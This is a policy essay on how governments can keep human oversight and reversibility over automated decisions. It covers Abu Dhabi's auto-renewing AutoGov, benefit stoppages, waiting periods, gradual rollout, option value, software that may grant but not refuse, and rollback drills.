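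Still, some people don't want the renewal, such as a shop owner who is about to close or a driver who is leaving the country. It is less clear what they can cancel, and until when, than what the system can do for them. Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, who chairs the department responsible for TAMM, told the conference that the system settles bills automatically "with the user's permission", according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi government service costs fall by 30% as satisfaction hits 92%* (2026). Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi to take AI government ambitions to GITEX 2026* reports that a planned addition called GovIQ, which will fill in forms and follow up applications, also requires consent. By these accounts, residents exercise their control when they sign up. None of the officials quoted mentions a period for cancelling a particular renewal or a right to a refund.

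How much that matters depends on the service. A resident can presumably cancel a medical appointment until the day itself, and the clinic can give the slot to somebody else. A licence fee is only money, so a refund would repair most of the damage. But paying a fine can end the dispute over whether the person owed it. In England, a driver who pays a council parking ticket normally gives up the right to challenge it. AutoGov can also pay parking fines, according to *Un gouvernement entièrement géré par l'IA*, published by the French technology site Clubic. If payment has the same effect in Abu Dhabi, a resident who gave general permission months ago could lose the right to object before knowing there was anything to object to.

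Two related designs leave people more control. In Ajman, another of the emirates, the government notifies business owners before their trade licence expires and directs them to an AI assistant, which then handles the renewal. Clubic explains that when a TAMM user photographs a broken street lamp, the app sends the report to the right office, which can't close the case until the user confirms the repair. AutoGov could combine the two by announcing each payment a week ahead, with a button to stop it. It could reasonably treat silence as agreement to pay for a licence, but it should wait for an answer before paying a fine.

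Officials in Abu Dhabi want people to keep making some decisions. Wesam Lootah, who runs the emirate's digital government body, says in Gulf News' *AI Everything Abu Dhabi* that human oversight remains essential where "accountability, fairness or public confidence are paramount". Al Kuttab wants every system to have a named person responsible for it and its decisions to be traceable, which resembles the tracing condition. But neither principle specifies whom a resident should contact about an unwanted renewal, and the TAMM assistant already handles 96% of enquiries and requests without human intervention.

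An Abu Dhabi resident who objects to the whole arrangement has fewer options than Leila, who can vote against the council that set the lights. Clubic points out that a royal family controls the state and much of the economy there, and that an app that pays parking fines also collects a great deal of data about each resident's life. Withdrawing permission would stop the next automatic payment, but it wouldn't by itself delete the record of where the person had parked.

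## When is an override after the fact enough?

An override after the fact is usually enough when a streaming service refuses a refund, and rarely enough when an agency stops a disability benefit. Six questions, taken in this order, help to tell such cases apart:

1. Can somebody undo the effect?
2. Will the affected person know of the decision in time?
3. Can they contest it at low cost?
4. Can the organisation find the decisions that depended on it?
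5. Is there an earlier record to return to?
6. Who bears the loss in the meantime?

The first question is whether anyone can undo the effect, because if nobody can, even a perfect appeals office won't help. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Every decision would fail a standard that strict.

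Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give a more usable definition for the actions of AI agents. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, someone who can restore it alone, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. Few decisions about people meet the last condition for long. Waghmare and Sufi therefore add a weaker class for actions that a further step can make good at a limited and known cost, as a refund often does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if making up for it would cost too much. The housing example fits this description, because the office could in principle move three households again but probably never will.

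People can disagree about whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools that agents use into classes, with help from AI. Sufi then rated a sample again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the first sorting, and 67 were stricter. An organisation that believes it can undo a decision should therefore test the reversal before relying on it.

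The table applies the questions to three invented cases.

| Question | Refused €12 streaming refund | Stopped disability benefit | Allocated school place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody undo the effect? | Yes, by paying €12 | The missed payment, but not the missed rent or medicine | Yes until term starts, then less each week |
| Will the person know in time? | Yes, the refusal appears on screen | Only if the letter comes well before payday | Yes, on the day of the offer |
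| Can they contest it at low cost? | Yes, if a person answers messages | Hardly, if they need medical evidence while ill and short of money | Yes, with a form and proof of address |
| Can the organisation find dependent decisions? | There are hardly any | Some, such as rent support, may be at other agencies | Yes, the same program placed the other children |
| Is there an earlier record? | The card payment | Last month's award | The addresses and rankings on the day |
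| Who bears the loss meanwhile? | A customer who can probably afford it | A claimant who probably can't | The child, or another child if places move |

The streaming service can refuse first and correct later. (Few customers will argue over €12, so it should also check a sample of the refusals that nobody contested.)

Reviewing the decision after the disability benefit has stopped isn't enough, because it can't undo the missed rent. The agency can easily avoid this by continuing to pay last month's amount while an official reviews the case. Even in *Mathews*, where the Supreme Court let payments stop before an oral hearing, the claimant could first reply in writing.

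For the school place, late review is enough only until term starts, so the school office should finish the appeals before then.

### Four designs

Where late review isn't enough, an organisation can change the point at which a human steps in.

Under *approval before execution*, an official must agree to each decision before it takes effect. In *LERA*, Liu (2026) wants this for every automated system that can cause irreversible effects. The system should do nothing until it receives a judgement that it can't make for itself. Liu warns that when work is urgent or plentiful, organisations may skip ordinary approval steps, weaken them or fill in the record afterwards. A gate that nobody can bypass would prevent this, but the official could still approve a decision without thinking about it. Liu accepts that LERA secures the authority of a judgement but doesn't improve its quality.

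Approval also takes staff time and interrupts the work. Waghmare and Sufi examined records of 1,209 ordinary tasks by AI agents and counted how often the agents would have had to ask a person under a cautious rule. The rule let an agent act alone only if the action changed nothing or the agent could restore the earlier state exactly. The agents would have asked 1,904 times, or for about one action in five. Of the 770 tasks that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have run without an interruption. Nobody had to answer these requests, so the records can't show how carefully people would have reviewed them. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that people who approve many actions grow complacent, and that checking a sample afterwards would catch more mistakes.

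Under a *waiting period with notice*, the agency announces its decision, waits perhaps a month, and carries it out unless the person objects. Meanwhile it has to keep paying, or keep the flat empty, even in the many cases where its decision was right. This design fails when the letter goes to an old address or the recipient can't face opening it, because the agency takes silence as agreement. The notice also gives a fraudster time to move the money.

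*Gradual execution* means acting on a small group first and checking the results before continuing. Suppose an agency plans to stop 10,000 claims, and 5% of those decisions are wrong. It stops 500 and phones 60 of the claimants. The chance that at least one of the 60 had their claim stopped by mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If a single faulty rule causes all the mistakes, the agency can fix it after wrongly stopping about 25 claims instead of 500. If the mistakes are unrelated typing errors, the agency learns roughly how common they are but can't prevent the next one.

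The first group in a trial bears the risk for everyone else, and a check after three days will miss harm that takes weeks to appear. The trial also has to resemble the full rollout. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot didn't, because it included an early payroll check that the 2025 rollout left until after payments were suspended.

*Execution with later review* is the cheapest design because the organisation pays to review only the decisions that people challenge. If a wrong decision goes unchallenged, the people affected bear the consequences.

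### What is a waiting period worth?

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions against people, 5% of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs the person €1,000. Without review, the 500 mistakes cost €500,000. With the invented values used earlier for appeals, late review repairs 6.05% of that loss, leaving about €469,800 in losses.

A waiting period raises one of those values, the share of the loss that a successful objection saves, from 70% to 100%, because people who win do so before they lose anything. The table shows the result for two contest rates. The contest rate is the share of people who object among those who learn of a wrong decision in time.

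| Design | Contest rate | Share of loss repaired or avoided | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late review | 12% | 6.05% | €469,800 |
| Waiting period | 12% | 8.64% | €456,800 |
| Late review | 30% | 15.12% | €424,400 |
| Waiting period | 30% | 21.6% | €392,000 |

The wait alone saves little when few people object. At the same contest rate of 12%, it saves about €13,000, or €1.30 per decision, which might just cover the cost of posting the letters. If the wait also raises the contest rate to 30%, it saves about €77,800, or €7.80 per decision. More than half of that comes from the extra objections, since late review with a 30% contest rate would already save €45,400.

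(People may well be readier to defend a payment that they still receive, but the 30% is invented. An agency would have to measure the effect.)

Having officials approve decisions before they take effect could save far more than late review. If officials caught half of the mistakes beforehand, the remaining loss would be €250,000, about €22 less per decision than with late review. A ten-minute check at €30 an hour would cost €5 per decision. But if tired officials caught only one mistake in 20, the remaining loss would be €475,000, slightly more than with late review.

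These sums assume that every mistake costs the same, that contesting a decision costs nothing, that reviewers decide before the waiting period ends and never reverse a correct decision, and that waiting is free. The agency was right in 9,500 of the 10,000 cases, and if waiting costs it more than about €8.20 in each of those, the total exceeds the €77,800 saved. This is likely where benefits are paid during the wait, because a month of almost any benefit costs more than €8.20.

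This comparison counts a euro paid to an ineligible person as equal to a euro that an eligible person loses. Few people would accept that when the eligible person may lose their home. But a waiting period is hard to justify for small losses that money can repair.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a further argument for delaying an irreversible step, which goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model, in which someone must choose whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, but land preserved this year can still be developed next year, when people know more about what it is worth. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out the value of being able to choose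 later.

In an invented example of the same reasoning, a city's software marks a parked car as abandoned. Scrapping the car earns the city €500, but there is a 5% chance that the owner still wants it, in which case it is worth €4,000 to her. Scrapping it today is worth €500 − 0.05 × €4,000 = €300 on average. If keeping the car counts as zero, scrapping it is the better choice under the ordinary comparison.

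Now suppose the city writes to the owner and waits a month, and that any owner who wants the car replies. In 95% of cases the city scraps the car and earns €500, and in the other 5% it gives the car back. The average is €475. The option value is the average result of choosing after learning, minus the best average result of choosing before:

**E[max(scrap, keep)] − max(E[scrap], E[keep]) = €475 − €300 = €175**

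Here *E* means the average over what may turn out to be true. The difference can't be negative, because someone who has learned more can still do what they would have done anyway. If a month's storage costs €60, waiting gains €115.

Fisher stresses that the option has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. If the city never writes to the owner, it pays €60 for storage and gains nothing. If only 12% of the owners who want their cars reply, the option is worth €21, which is less than the storage cost. Waiting is worth the cost only if at least about a third of them reply.

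*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that the size of the gain in practice is an empirical question. It describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but valuing the forests properly mattered much more. A benefits agency should likewise start by finding out how much a wrongly stopped payment harms the claimant.

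Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". An owner's reply to a letter is an example. But many faults in a program show up only when it handles real cases, so an agency that simply waits learns nothing about them. Gradual execution is then better than waiting, preferably starting with decisions that are easy to correct.

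### When acting first is the cautious choice

Option value is a reason to take the step that is easier to reverse, and sometimes that step is to act. A bank that blocks a suspicious transfer can release it an hour later, but money that has reached a thief's account may be gone for good. The OECD similarly points out that governments can't recover what they spend on preventing global warming, but the warming that happens while they wait may be irreversible too.

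Some emergencies leave no time for approval, as when a computer is sending stolen data out of a company. Ghanem wants an accountable person to decide in advance which actions the security software may take by itself. Each must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs approval, and if it can't wait for approval, the software may not take it. He treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". The software could block a suspicious source of traffic, for example, if the block expires automatically. It could disconnect a live machine only if somebody had tested how to restore it.

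Ghanem reports no trial of this framework, but automatic expiry would also be useful outside security. If a suspended benefit restarted after two weeks unless staff had found evidence against the claimant, the agency rather than the claimant would lose money when reviews were slow.

Acting first can also get money to people sooner. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit of €400 a month, 950 of them are eligible, and officials take a month to approve them. If software pays everyone immediately, €380,000 reaches eligible people a month earlier, and €20,000 goes to people who aren't eligible. The agency can ask for the €20,000 back, but it will probably not recover all of it.

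In some places, nobody is available to approve an AI's decision before it takes effect. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe software used in Tanzania to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, including in clinics where nobody is trained to read them. In an early study, the software had an 84% chance of scoring a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Brown and Yamoah object that patients aren't told about the software and have no formal way to ask for a human check. They want a patient or clinician to be able to stop any such result before it affects care.

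That would protect patients where a second reader is available, even remotely. In clinics without one, it could mean that nobody reads the X-ray, and the paper leaves the question of whether human review is feasible there to future research. A false alarm leads to another test, but a false all-clear can send an infectious person home untreated.

### Software that may grant but not refuse

The clinic could let the software order further tests by itself but have a person confirm each all-clear. Similar rules already exist for some decisions. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Canada's immigration department lets software approve part of some routine visitor visa applications, but only an officer may refuse an application.

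Such a rule lets staff spend their time on the decisions that people would otherwise have to challenge. If software approves 600 of 1,000 applications, the same staff have two and a half times as long for each of the other 400. The advantage disappears if the office then cuts its staff by 60%.

Applicants whom the software doesn't approve still have to wait, and for someone with no income, a three-month queue is much like a refusal. An official who knows the software didn't approve an application may also take that as a warning sign, unless the office mixes in some applications that the software would have approved.

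A wrong approval can cause harm too if the agency later demands the money back. Such demands did serious harm to Dutch parents who had received childcare advances. If software grants a benefit in error and the recipient hasn't lied, the agency should normally bear the loss.

The rule doesn't work at all for things in short supply. When the school program gives Carl the last place at East, it also refuses that place to Ben.

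### What must exist before the first decision

Correcting a decision late depends on preparations that an organisation can hardly make once something has gone wrong, such as saving the earlier state. England could replace its 2020 grades with teachers' grades within days because the exam boards already held them. Waghmare and Sufi want a system to confirm, before it acts, that it has saved the earlier state, and otherwise to treat the action as irreversible.

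Undoing an AI's decision by restoring a saved copy can erase changes people made afterward. In one test, an agent changed a document and somebody else then edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved that edit if the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the conflict for a person to resolve if they were on the same line. An agency that restores a claimant's old record must likewise keep any new address she has reported since.

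The organisation also needs a log that connects each decision to the records it used. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep information from one task to the next, recommends such a log so that people who find a bad record have a limited list of decisions to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any way to roll back a change. One system it describes, Engram, marks outdated facts as invalid but never deletes them, so people can look up what the system treated as true on an earlier date.

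Somebody must have the authority to suspend the program, even when a fault is only suspected. The Global Privacy Assembly has urged organisations to name a person who can trigger a re-examination of the whole decision process. Ghanem wants the power to halt a system kept outside it, because an attacker who has corrupted the system may also have corrupted its internal checks. In New Zealand, a supervisor with this authority could have paused the wrongful stopping of energy payments in May, three months before senior leaders heard about it.

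An agency needs money to repair harm, and a law that lets it spend the money that way. For the 10,000 decisions above, an agency that budgets only for the harm it expects to repair after appeals would set aside about €30,000, or €3 per decision. Repairing all the harm would cost €50 per decision, and an agency that can't afford that is relying on most of the people it wrongs not to appeal.

Staff should rehearse reversals, because an undo that works in the ordinary case may fail in an unusual one. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented undo for Git, a program that tracks versions of files. It normally restored everything they measured, but it lost the record of an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. These were small tests on made-up files, but they suggest drills should include unusual cases.

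Ghanem recommends regular drills that record how long it takes to halt a system. The Global Privacy Assembly suggests "secret shopping", in which an organisation inserts wrong decisions into the process to see whether its overseers notice. People who carry out a reversal also need to know what it won't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that shows which steps a rollback would restore and clearly marks the effects it can't reverse.

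A benefits agency could run such a drill by stopping 50 invented claims, each linked to rent support and free school meals, and timing how long staff take to restore everything. If the payments return in two days but the school meals take six weeks, the agency knows what to fix before it stops a real claim.
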